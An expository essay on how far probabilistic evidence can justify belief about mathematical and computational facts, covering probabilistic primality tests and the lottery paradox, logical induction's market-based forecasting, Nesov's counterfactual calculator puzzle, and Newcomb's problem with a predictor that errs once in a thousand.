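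Hamami agrees that the woman's belief about n responds to the facts, but argues that her belief about the next base does not. If that base were going to show that n is composite, she would still expect it not to. He also points out that if she knows n is prime, she can deduce that her run was not one of the rare ones in which a composite number passes, and he finds it absurd that she could learn this from the run itself.

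This reasoning also casts doubt on whether ordinary proofs give knowledge. Someone who has checked a long deductive proof can deduce from its conclusion that her checking did not lead her to a false theorem. If that is equally absurd, mathematicians know far fewer theorems than they think. Hamami therefore needs a relevant difference between bad luck in a probabilistic test and an overlooked mistake in a proof, and he draws on two philosophers who have tried to explain what is wrong with lottery beliefs.

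Sharon Ryan's explanation is that the ticket-holder has evidence against her belief, because she knows that some ticket will or may win. Similarly, a user of the test knows that it will sometimes pass composite numbers. But mathematicians also know that journals have published false proofs, so this kind of evidence doesn't distinguish the test from published proofs.

Martin Smith's explanation does better. Evidence gives a claim what he calls normic support if the claim being false despite that evidence would be abnormal and require an explanation. Nobody has to explain why a particular ticket won, or why a composite number happened to pass on randomly drawn bases. But if a published proof has a false conclusion, somebody must have made a mistake. Smith's condition therefore separates deductive from probabilistic proofs regardless of how often either kind fails. However, he requires normic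 support for justified belief as well as for knowledge. His view therefore implies that fifty passed rounds do not even justify believing that a number is prime, which is hard to accept. Hamami says that his own argument leaves room for justified belief based on a probabilistic proof.

Smith's condition may also favour evidence whose strength nobody can calculate. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Paseau reports that computers have confirmed it up to about 4 × 10^18, and that larger even numbers tend to be the sum of two primes in more ways. Nobody knows how likely a false conjecture would be to survive these checks, but a departure from the pattern would suggest some unknown mathematical phenomenon. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, proposes a "no-miracle" principle that a surprising statement,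 if sufficiently natural, will be true only if it is true for a reason. Lange (2025), in *Inference to the Best Explanation as a Form of Non-Deductive Reasoning*, argues that the best explanation of mathematical evidence is often a proof of the conjecture. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would therefore call for an explanation, while a composite number that passed fifty rounds of the probabilistic test would not. By Smith's standard, the evidence for the conjecture could therefore justify belief even though the test could not.

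Paseau offers a more general defence. He surveys leading accounts of knowledge, such as justified true belief, belief produced by a reliable process, and belief that could not easily have been false. Each either allows mathematical knowledge without proof or does not apply to mathematics. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive. Normic support, for instance, can exclude a randomised test without mentioning deduction. A defender could also accept that lottery ticket-holders know they will lose, though Hamami is aware of only two epistemologists who have done so.

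### Combining a thousand results

Theorems can be joined without loss, but independent results that are each 99.9% likely to be right become less certain together as their number N grows, because the chance that they are all right is 0.999^N:

| Number of results | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 693 | just under 50% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Someone who accepts any statement that is at least 99.9% likely to be true will accept each of the 1,000 results but also believe that at least one is probably false. The philosopher Henry Kyburg raised this problem in 1961, in a version of the lottery paradox that concerns reasonable acceptance rather than knowledge.

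Fallis asks whether mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs because errors could accumulate, since theorems are built on other theorems and one false result could undermine many more. He answers that deductive proofs are not certain either. If one published proof in a hundred were wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that 100 of them were all sound would also be about 37%. However, if nobody has made a mistake in any of 1,000 deductive proofs, all 1,000 conclusions are true, whereas 1,000 flawless runs of a randomised test can still include a false result.

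Running more rounds of a primality test makes up for the confidence lost when many results are combined. The chance that at least one result is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are not independent. By Burthe's theorem, a number drawn at random that has passed ten rounds has at most about one chance in a million of being composite, so the probability that 1,000 such numbers are all prime is at least 99.9%.

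### Applying the arguments to predictions of people

Fallis's comparison also applies to the job-offer program. If an agent's decision procedure takes a million steps, a person who works through it by hand will probably make a mistake, and a program that has been right 999 times in 1,000 may well be more reliable. But the reliability lost by combining results is harder to recover than with a probabilistic test, where extra rounds reduce the chance of error. If a firm makes 1,000 job offers and the program predicts "accept" for every one, running it again won't help if it is deterministic, because it will give the same answers.

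Transferability depends much more on the customs of mathematics. As Easwaran notes, readers in the experimental sciences have to trust that an experiment took place as reported. Nobody expects a forecast about a job offer to meet a stricter standard. Selective reporting is still a danger, though. A seller who tested the program on 5,000 agents and published only the 1,000 most successful cases would mislead readers in the same way as an author who picks misleading bases. Even if the program printed its entire calculation, a reader could verify only that this description of the agent leads to "accept", and she would have to trust whoever wrote the description.

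The lottery argument applies to predictions of an agent with almost no change. Anyone who knows from the printout alone that the agent will accept can deduce that today's prediction is not the one in a thousand that fails. If it is absurd to suppose that someone could learn from a primality test alone that the test has not erred, it is equally absurd to suppose that someone could learn from the printout alone that the prediction has not failed.

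Evidence about people, however, may include more than odds. Silva (2025), writing about standards of proof in law, argues that evidence of someone's character can provide normic support when it rests on knowledge of her goal-directed dispositions. Suppose the program prints "accept" because the agent has been working towards this job for years. If she refused, people would look for an explanation. If the program prints "accept" only because 999 out of 1,000 similar people accepted, a refusal might be no more puzzling than a winning lottery ticket. By Smith's standard, the first prediction could be knowledge even though the result of a primality test with a far smaller chance of error is not.

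The distinction can affect what a user does with the prediction. A recruiter who knew that the agent would accept could turn down the runner-up immediately. If she is only 99.9% sure, she has to consider how bad a mistake would be. Suppose losing both candidates would be 5,000 times as bad as keeping the runner-up waiting another day. A one-in-a-thousand risk of that loss is then five times as bad as the delay, so she should wait before turning him down.

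## A forecaster that learns the outputs of programs

The recruiter's 99.9% confidence is based on the job-offer program's record, but it is confidence in a mathematical fact about what the agent's decision procedure outputs. Ordinary probability theory can't explain how a record could justify this confidence, because it doesn't allow uncertainty about the output of a computation. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016 to allow for this uncertainty. They treat probabilities as market prices, and they count the prices as reasonable if no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited money from them at limited risk.

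### Why ordinary probability allows no doubt about a computation

The argument that rules out doubt about a digit of pi also applies to the output of a decision procedure. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls probabilities coherent if they obey the usual laws. If a program finishes, writing out the steps of its run proves what it outputs. A reasoner with coherent probabilities who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of the output before anyone runs the program.

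She can still be unsure about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and she can learn by adopting a new axiom. But she can't change her mind by thinking for longer, which is how people usually learn mathematics. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gives an example of this in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure that it is right. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. Beforehand, she thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this check, so its total chance of passing was 60%. Her confidence should now rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

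This is an ordinary use of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, but it depends on the 60%. The formula provably passes the check, so a coherent reasoner would have been certain of that from the start and learned nothing from the friend's remark.

The usual defence of coherence is that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks the rules a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that this standard is too strict for people who can't compute everything, because the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that his customer doesn't. If he has run the agent's decision procedure and seen it output "refuse", he can sell the recruiter a bet on "accept" that is bound to lose, however sensible her 99.9% was. Logical induction keeps the betting test but limits the bookmaker's computing power and the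 losses he may risk.

### Prices, proofs and traders

In logical induction, every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A market lists prices for these shares every day, and a price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75%. Traders may buy or sell any share at the listed price.

Proofs become available slowly. In Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example, the proofs available on day n are those of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Prices are meant to become sensible long before the relevant proofs appear.

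Each trader is a computer program that, on day n, takes in all the prices so far and issues orders to buy or sell. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n^10.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, calculated each day in every way that the proofs so far allow, never falls below some fixed loss but has no upper limit. For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and its holdings gain 50 cents a day from then on.

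In another comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham explains how an algorithm can find prices that no trader can exploit. It simulates the traders and combines their orders to form one super-trader, which can exploit a market whenever any of them can. It then looks for prices at which the super-trader places no orders. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm finds such prices only approximately, but the super-trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, so its total gain never exceeds $1.

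Such prices exist only if orders change smoothly as prices change. An agent might look up today's price of "she will accept" and accept only if it is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, they would trade at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so that there is always a price between a trader's buying and selling prices at which it does neither. They prove that for an infinite sequence of sentences with the same structure as the one about this agent, the price tends to 50 cents and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

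### What the theorems promise

A logical inductor's price for any provable sentence tends to $1 over time, and its price for any refutable sentence tends to $0. A program that waited for proofs could achieve that too. The more useful theorems concern prices before the proofs are found.

One result covers long computations. Suppose an efficient procedure can write out an endless list of theorems, one a day, although their proofs get longer and longer. The market's price for the nth theorem on day n tends to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though no general proof of this exists. One can prove it for any single input by running the program. For large enough n, the market prices "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" at nearly $1 by day n, even if the program would finish running only long afterwards. The prices of "it prints 0",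 "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" on that input also come to add up to about $1 before it is clear which is true.

"Logical Induction" compares the forecaster to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often worked without proofs. Once Hardy has confirmed enough of these claims, he starts to trust later ones that he can't prove.

Other lists mix true and false sentences unpredictably. A list is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences tends to p on the whole list and on every infinite sublist that an efficient procedure can pick out, even using the market's prices. The price of the nth sentence on day n then tends to p. If very distant digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. The price for a particular digit moves to zero or $1 only once a calculation settles it.

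Other theorems concern calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the sentences she rates at 80% are true, and likewise for other percentages. If a logical inductor keeps pricing sentences on a list at about 80 cents, and the share of true ones among them settles down, it settles at about 80%. Calibration alone is weak, because a forecaster can rate some certainties at 80% to make up for overconfidence elsewhere. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that if an efficient procedure picks out an endless part of the list, and the average gap between price and truth on that part settles down, it settles at zero.

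The condition about settling down matters because mathematical sentences can be true or false together. One of the paper's examples is a list in blocks of 1, 10, 100 sentences and so on, where every sentence in a block is the claim that the same very distant digit of pi is even. The tenth block contains a billion sentences, which are either all true or all false. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each sentence 50%, and a logical inductor's prices do tend to 50 cents. But the share of true sentences can swing back and forth forever, so a forecaster's record may look terrible even though the probabilities were right. The average gap is guaranteed to tend to zero, even on irregular lists, if an efficient procedure can find out how each case turned out before the next one needs a price.

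### A rule that is wrong once in a thousand

This example uses an endless list of decision programs, each with a description of a job offer built in. Every program eventually prints "accept" or "refuse", but only well after the prediction of its output is due. A rule, perhaps based on a few features of the code, predicts each output almost immediately, and in the long run it is right 999 times in 1,000. On day n the market prices the sentence "the rule is right about program n".

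If efficient traders can find no pattern in the errors, the list is pseudorandom with frequency 0.999, and the price tends to 99.9 cents. If the price kept straying from that value, a trader could profit. Buying at 99 cents would earn an average of 0.9 cents a share, and selling at 99.95 cents would earn an average of 0.05 cents. The trader could go on doing this at limited risk by keeping its stakes small and waiting for earlier bets to pay out.

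Suppose that the rule is wrong about programs 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on, and right about all the others. Its error rate is still one in a thousand, and a constant price of 99.9 cents would still be perfectly calibrated. But a trader could sell a share on every thousandth program for 99.9 cents and never have to pay out. It could also buy a share on each of the other 999 for a profit of 0.1 cents apiece. Together these trades would earn almost $2 per thousand programs. A logical inductor's prices therefore tend to zero for every thousandth program and to $1 for the rest, even though nobody has yet run those programs.

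This would change what the recruiter should do. Losing both candidates is 5,000 times as bad as a day's delay, so a one-in-a-thousand risk was a reason to wait. If the errors fall on every thousandth program and the prices have come to reflect this, she no longer needs to wait. She can act on the prediction for any agent the rule predicts correctly and reverse it for the others, because there are only two options.

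A partial pattern removes only part of the doubt. Suppose 1% of the programs belong to a type that is easy to recognise from the code, and the rule is wrong about one in ten of these and never wrong about the rest. The overall error rate is again one in a thousand:

| Where the errors fall | Price of "the rule is right here" |
|---|---|
| No pattern that efficient traders can find | Tends to 99.9 cents for every program |
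| Every thousandth program | Tends to zero for those programs and $1 for the rest |
| One in ten programs of a recognisable type, with no further pattern | Tends to 90 cents for that type and $1 for the rest |

The same approach shows how far one can trust many predictions at once. Divide the list into blocks of 1,000 programs. If the errors behave like independent coin tosses, the rule is right about a whole block 36.8% of the time, and the price of "the rule is right about every program in this block" tends to 36.8 cents. If instead every block contains exactly one error, in a place no efficient trader can guess before the results come in, the price for each program still tends to 99.9 cents. The price for the whole block tends to zero, because the market also trades sentences about blocks, and "this block contains an error" is always a theorem. A user who knew only the price for each program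 could not tell these two cases apart.

### Mathematical doubt managed by track record

In the patternless case, the forecaster bases its price of 99.9 cents on how often the rule has been right, as it would for a weighted coin, and not on any proof about the particular program. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if someone decided the truth of each sentence on a list by tossing a coin with a 99.9% chance of heads, the list would almost certainly meet their definition of pseudorandom. An efficient reasoner should therefore assign the same prices to a patternless list of program outputs as to a list of coin tosses.

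Prices also change over time much as ordinary probabilities do. When a perfectly coherent person expects evidence tomorrow, her degree of belief today equals the average degree of belief she expects to have after seeing it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for logical inductors, with calculation taking the place of evidence. For example, a price of 99.9 cents fits a 99.9% chance that the price will go to $1 when the program is run and a 0.1% chance that it will go to zero.

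Doubt about a program depends on how much the reasoner can compute, unlike doubt about a fair toss of the weighted coin. "Pseudorandom" means that procedures with a certain amount of computing time find no pattern, but a reasoner with more time might. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter definition of efficiency, such as a limit proportional to n², would give a faster but less capable inductor. The same list of errors could then have a price of 99.9 cents in the faster market and prices of zero and $1 in the slower one.

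Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, claim that logical inductors avoid treating deterministic outputs as random. (Critch also co-wrote the paper on logical induction.) It would be more accurate to say that logical inductors stop treating outputs as random when an efficient procedure could show that they are not. The original claim is right about the rule that fails on every thousandth program, where a forecaster who treated the errors as random would keep every price at 99.9 cents. It is also right about blocks that always contain one error, because if the errors were independent, more than a third of blocks would have none. But if efficient traders can find no pattern, the prices are the same as they would be for a weighted coin, even though every output is deterministic.

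### Limits of the guarantees

All these theorems describe what happens eventually, and they don't determine today's price for a prediction about the agent the recruiter is waiting for. A logical inductor with all its prices on day 23 set to zero is still a logical inductor, because the definition allows any finite number of bad days. The record of 999 in 1,000 is also finite, so a market could satisfy the criterion and still price the next prediction at 20 cents.

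Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is no general formula for how long to wait before relying on the prices. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, in parallel, for a price that is too low after the calculated day. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem tends to something below $1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. But no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist.

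The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical. It cannot choose which calculations to do next, so a user cannot direct it at the one question she cares about. A recruiter with an hour to spare, for example, would want to spend it on this agent's decision procedure.

Randomised algorithms have only an indirect role, because the traders make no random choices. A trader can run the Miller-Rabin test with bases from a pseudorandom generator and buy shares in "this number is prime" when the number passes. The trader's effect on prices depends on how much money it makes with those bases. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that one could build an inductor that receives a random bit every day, but do not develop the idea.

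### Questions that a known computation would settle

Alex Mennen, who has written about logical induction, reserves the term "logical uncertainty" for doubt that a known computation would settle. For example, anyone with enough computing power could find out whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. He uses "mathematical uncertainty" for doubt that no known procedure is sure to settle, such as doubt about the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

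By this standard, logical induction seems too ambitious. It assigns a price to every sentence, but most of the theorems about its good behaviour concern sentences that the axioms can prove or refute. For other sentences, the criterion guarantees little about the price except that it will not tend to $0 or $1. A logical inductor also takes its evidence from the proofs of a single formal system, while mathematicians have other grounds for believing conjectures.

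Mennen suggests opening the market in a sentence only after a proof appears that some computation would settle it. This alone would not improve the guarantees. But the proof that no formula can give the waiting time relies on sentences for which no such computation exists, so a method that excludes them might learn at a known rate. He also thinks the restriction would sacrifice little of practical value. For example, an eavesdropper with an encrypted message already has a procedure for decoding it and lacks only the time to run it.

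One commenter objects that general truths help people with particular calculations. Suppose someone wants to know the first digit of the number of ways to arrange 100 objects. A program that counted the arrangements one by one would never finish in practice, but if she knows that n objects always have n! arrangements (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), she can get the answer almost immediately. A forecaster that considered only particular computations would need some other way to use such general facts. Mennen replies that his restricted market could still include the claim for any given n, because one can see in advance that counting would settle it. The general statement about all n is harder to fit in. The commenter grants that probabilities may not suit such statements, but insists that a forecaster has to reason about them somehow or lose to others who can.

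If we know that an agent's decision procedure finishes, we know a computation that would settle what it outputs. Some agents, though, might deliberate forever. Given an endless list of agents that never decide, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "agent n decides within the time limit" tends to zero as n grows, for any time limit that a program can calculate from n. But if the axioms cannot prove that a particular agent never decides, the inductor's probability for "she decides eventually" does not tend to zero.

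## An unreliable calculator and the case in which it showed the other answer

A reasoner can use logical induction to judge how sure to be of a program's output. She may also wonder whether she can still rely on that output when considering a case in which the program printed something else. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory, posted a thought experiment about this on LessWrong in 2011.

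A woman is taking a test. One question asks whether Q is even, where Q is a formula that equals a whole number but is too complicated for her to work out. She has no reason to expect "even" more than "odd". She types the formula into an old calculator, which gives the right answer 99% of the time and makes errors at random, so entering the same formula again could give a different answer. It shows "even", and she writes that on her test sheet.

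Omega, an all-powerful and trustworthy being, then appears. It asks her to consider the counterfactual case in which she typed in the same formula on the same occasion and the calculator showed "odd". She must decide what final answer Omega will write on the test sheet in that case, whatever her counterpart there would have written. Nesov later clarified that Omega will follow her instruction in every possible case where the calculator shows "odd", not just in one selected case. The question is whether she should tell Omega to write "even".

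### The argument for each answer

She is 99% sure that Q is even. Whether Q is even is a mathematical fact and doesn't depend on what the calculator displays. If Q is even in her own case, it is also even in the counterfactual one, where the calculator must have made one of its rare mistakes. So she should say "even".

But suppose she had planned her answers before using the calculator. She would have given the four possibilities these probabilities:

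| | Calculator shows "even" | Calculator shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Q is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

When the calculator shows "odd", Q is odd 99% of the time. A plan to write whatever the calculator shows is right with probability 0.495 + 0.495, or 99%. A plan to always write "even" is right with probability 0.495 + 0.005, or 50%, no better than guessing. So if she chooses updatelessly, using the probabilities she had before she looked, she should say "odd".

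The disagreement grows as the calculator becomes more reliable. If the calculator errs once in a thousand, the probabilities for the cases that show "odd" are 0.0005 (Q even) and 0.4995 (Q odd). The plan that follows the display is then right 99.9% of the time, while writing "even" in both cases is still right only 50% of the time.

| Error rate | Chance that Q is even, given that she saw "even" | Chance that Q is even in the "odd" cases, judged beforehand | Gap in percentage points |
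|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 98 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8 |

A more accurate calculator gives her a better reason to believe "even" after it shows "even", but it would have given her counterpart, who saw "odd", an equally good reason to believe "odd".

### Logical and observational knowledge

Nesov uses the puzzle to contrast observational knowledge, which someone gets by looking at a calculator's display, with logical knowledge, which she gets by thinking the matter through herself. People usually assume that logical knowledge applies in any case they imagine. Someone who has proved that there is no largest prime doesn't give that up when she imagines that it rained yesterday. But knowledge from the calculator that Q is even seems to apply only in cases where the calculator showed "even". Nesov asks why it is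 limited to those cases, and whether logical knowledge has similar limits.

The argument for "even" relies on the fact that Q is the same in every case, but her grounds for an opinion about Q could still differ between cases. In Saul Kripke's example, which Adam discusses in a student essay, a computer works out whether a number is prime. The answer is a necessary truth, but someone who reads it could have had a different experience.

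Nesov also describes a variant in which the reasoner has far better evidence than her counterpart. She has used a process that is wrong once in a trillion times, and it gave "even". Her counterpart has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it showed "odd". Nesov says that an updateless reasoner must still go with the old calculator because, judged beforehand, Q is odd in 90% of the cases where that calculator shows "odd".

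Her instruction to Omega can't pass on what she has learned, though it seems perverse to ignore a trillion-to-one result in favour of a bad calculator. Omega follows the instruction of someone who got "even", whatever Q is. If Q is odd, such a person is a one-in-a-trillion rarity, but Omega still does what she would say, so the instruction can't vary with Q. If she could telephone her counterpart instead, the counterpart should certainly believe her, because she would have reported "odd" if the process had given "odd".

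Nesov extends this to proofs. Someone who has proved that Q is even may have made a mistake, so she should again follow the old calculator for a case where it showed "odd". He tentatively concludes that even logical knowledge applies only to the event that produced it. This conclusion is too general, because it depends on how Omega uses her instruction, and because she can safely apply some results to other cases.

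### How Omega chooses the case

Many commenters on the puzzle said that the answer depends on how Omega chose the counterfactual case. One considered 100 possible cases with the same Q, in 99 of which the calculator is right. Someone Omega visits can have her own result copied onto the sheets of everyone whose calculator disagreed with hers, or she can let each sheet match the calculator in its own case. Copying makes all 100 sheets right if her calculator was right, and all of them wrong if hers was the one that erred. Matching always gives 99 right answers.

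The commenter assumed that Omega was as likely to visit someone whose calculator had erred as someone whose calculator was right. Changing that assumption changes the result:

| Omega's rule | Right answers if she copies her result | Right answers if each sheet matches its display |
|---|---|---|
| Visit everyone who sees "even", and nobody else | 50% | 99% |
| Visit one of the 100 people at random | 99% on average | 99% |
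| Visit one at random, and count only the sheet of one person whose calculator disagreed with hers | 99% | 1% |

If Omega visits whoever sees "even", it visits the 99 people with working calculators when Q is even and the one person with the faulty reading when Q is odd. Q is equally likely to be even or odd beforehand, which gives the 50%. This rule fits Nesov's clarified description, so "odd" is the right answer to the puzzle he set. People who answer "even" with 99% confidence are in effect assuming the last rule in the table, where each visit affects one sheet and most visits go to people with correct readings.

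Another commenter described the choice in a way that matches the tie under the middle rule. Saying "even" has a 99% chance of doing better in 1% of cases and a 1% chance of doing worse in 99% of them, so the expected gain and loss are equal. The commenter preferred "odd" because he would rather be wrong in a few cases for certain than risk being wrong in nearly all of them.

A reasoner can also arrive at a tie by mistake. Under Nesov's rule, she might first update to 99% for "even" and then note that there are 99 times as many sheets to correct if Q is odd. She overlooks that if Q is even, 99 people are giving the same instruction about one sheet, so she has counted their agreement 99 times. Paul Christiano found a similar error in a case where many copies of one person bet on a mathematical statement, each using a calculator that is 99% reliable. A copy that sees "true" raises its confidence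 to 99%, then reasons that 99 times as many copies share its reading if the statement is true. It ends up betting as if it were 99.99% sure. Christiano avoids the error by starting from the earlier probabilities and counting the evidence only once.

Someone else suggested a more symmetrical version, which Nesov thought elegant. Whichever answer the calculator shows, Omega lets the woman decide what is written on the sheet of her counterpart, who sees the other answer. If both order the answer they see, each woman's sheet shows the opposite of her display and is wrong 99% of the time. If both order the opposite of what they see, each sheet matches the display and is right 99% of the time. Always ordering "even", or always "odd", makes a sheet right 50% of the time. So the woman who sees "even" should again order "odd".

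If Omega had instead run the calculator a second time and reported that it showed "odd", she would have one reading each way, and the chance that Q is even would return to 50%. But the second reading would be an actual observation of Q, not a counterfactual one.

### Changing the display or the calculation

One reply is that she should say "even" if Omega only changes the display, and "odd" if Omega repairs an error inside the calculator. Philosophers can formally describe a change to the display alone with a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains how the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses such models. To suppose that a variable had a certain value, one sets it to that value, deletes the equation that normally determines it and leaves the other equations unchanged.

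In the calculator's model, an equation makes the display depend on Q and on whether an error occurs. Setting the display to "odd" deletes that equation, so the display is no longer evidence about Q. The woman's own reading still supports "even", so she should answer "even". Planning beforehand would give the same answer if Omega always took a calculator that was about to show "even" and made it show "odd", because Q is even in 99% of those cases.

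Changing the calculator's inner workings is less simple than the reply suggests. If Omega makes the calculator show "odd" by repairing an error, Q must be odd. But after seeing "even", she is 99% sure that the calculator made no error. In that case, Omega would have to introduce an error to make it show "odd", and Q would still be even.

Ordinary language makes the same distinction. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Similarly, if she has misread the display and it actually shows "odd", then Q is probably odd. If it had shown "odd", Q's parity would have been the same. The second sentence about Q is correct, and it explains much of the appeal of answering "even". However, Nesov's Omega acts without tampering with anything. It acts in all the cases where the calculator shows "odd",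 and in nearly all of those the calculator has worked normally.

### Whether mathematics plays a special part

A hidden coin gives the same puzzle. Someone shakes a sealed box with a coin inside and checks it with a scanner that is right 99% of the time. The scanner shows "heads". Omega asks what to write in the case where the coin landed the same way but the scanner showed "tails". The probabilities and arguments are the same as for Q. Nesov agreed that nothing important had changed. He had chosen a mathematical question so that he could go on to ask about proofs and show that they don't give a person a special kind of knowledge that would help here.

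The one difference is that Omega has to specify that the coin landed the same way, while nobody needs to specify that Q's parity is the same. This led one critic to object that Q is either even in every possible world or odd in every possible world, so weighing up worlds of both kinds can't be legitimate. Nesov replied that people who don't know which it is have to consider both, including the impossible one. Halpern and Pucella needed such impossible worlds merely to describe what a user learns from a primality test. If the critic were right, the woman could not have given "even" a probability of one half before using the calculator, or 99% afterwards, and the argument for "even" would fail along with the argument for "odd".

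Another commenter doubted that any separate logical knowledge remains. To decide whether 2 + 2 is even, a person might picture two pairs of dots and match them up, or go through a proof in her head. Either way she relies on her brain, which is another imperfect calculator. If her counterpart's brain had reached a different answer, she should want that answer written on the counterpart's sheet.

Nesov accepted part of this. He replied that a person needs some method to think about the flaws in her methods, and that at this level she simply carries out the reasoning. When the woman compares 0.005 with 0.495, for example, she is doing arithmetic, not reading the answer off a display. She can question that arithmetic, but only by relying on further reasoning. The commenter's point therefore holds for any particular result, but not for all of a person's reasoning at once.

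### Results that carry over

The two answers conflict only if the woman knew little about Q beforehand. Suppose she had been 99.99% sure from another source that Q was even, and the calculator errs once in a thousand. When it shows "odd", Q is still even about 91% of the time, so she should say "even" whichever way she reasons. Judged beforehand, "odd" is the better instruction only if her earlier confidence in "even" was lower than the calculator's reliability. Likewise, someone with strong independent grounds for the answer to a sum like 2 + 2 should attribute a counterpart's different answer to a mistake.

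A result can also apply to the other case if the device gave no answer there. One commenter imagined a theorem prover that has been reliable so far. The woman enters "Q is even" and plans to guess if the prover is still working after five minutes. After four minutes it shows "Proven", and Omega asks about the case in which it was still working after five. If even and odd formulas are equally likely to take that long, "even" and "odd" were equally good guesses beforehand. She now has a proof that Q is even, so she can say "even" without making the original plan any worse.

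The conflict also doesn't arise with the Miller-Rabin primality test, but for a different reason. Suppose n has passed fifty rounds with random bases, and Omega asks her what to write in the cases where the test found n composite. A prime never fails the test, so her instruction matters only if n is composite. She should say "composite", and she can still be as sure as before that n is prime.

### The program that predicted "accept"

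The job-offer program is like the calculator if it errs at random in one run out of a thousand. Suppose a recruiter thought an agent equally likely to accept or refuse, and the program then printed "accept". She is now 99.9% sure that the agent's decision procedure yields "accept", and she can rely on this in all her decisions about the offer. If she also had to write an instruction for all the cases in which the program printed "refuse" about this agent, she should write "expect a refusal". The output of a decision procedure is a mathematical fact, but that gives her no reason to write "expect an acceptance" there.

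This changes if she knew beforehand that refusals are very rare. If only one agent in 10,000 refuses, a "refuse" printout would be right about 9% of the time, so she should write "expect an acceptance" whichever printout she gets.

She also has to know why the program would have printed "refuse". If she imagines that a faulty printer swapped the words, she should still expect the agent to accept. If she imagines an agent with a different decision procedure, she has changed the question the program was answering, as though she had typed a different formula into the calculator.

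If the program is deterministic and prints "accept" for a description of the agent, it couldn't have printed "refuse" for the same description, whereas the old calculator could have shown "odd". Before running the program, the recruiter could sensibly plan for both printouts because she didn't know which one it would produce. Once it has printed "accept", her plan for "refuse" covers a case that was never possible, even if "accept" is the one prediction in a thousand that the program gets wrong.

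## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that errs once in a thousand

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction concerns the agent who has to act on it, whereas a recruiter who reads "accept" on a printout learns about somebody else's decision procedure. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone and leave the $1,000 in the transparent one. Suppose its forecasts match people's choices 999 times in 1,000.

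### What the accuracy is worth

An evidential theorist weighs each payoff by its probability given the act. If she takes one box, she expects

0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $0 = $999,000.

If she takes both boxes, she expects

0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000.

Taking one box would still be better with a far worse predictor. If the accuracy is q, one box is worth 1,000,000q dollars and two boxes are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q dollars, so one box is better whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. This threshold depends on the prizes. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, use prizes of $1 and $10 and a predictor that is right 80% of the time. One box is then worth $8 and two are worth $3, and two boxes would be better only if the accuracy fell below 55%.

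These sums assume that the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of the large prize, an evidential theorist favors taking only the opaque box if it is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier to be full when she takes it alone than when she takes both. An overall accuracy of 99.9% does not guarantee this difference. If 999 people in 1,000 take one box, a predictor that always forecasts "one box" is that accurate, but the opaque box is always full, so anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000.

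The sums also use the agent's own probabilities. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* points out that she faces Newcomb's problem as long as she believes that someone has predicted her choice, even if suitable predictors are hard to find.

A functional decision theorist gets the same figures by supposing that the output of her decision procedure changes and the prediction changes with it. For a predictor with 99% accuracy, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. At 99.9%, these become $999,000 and $2,000.

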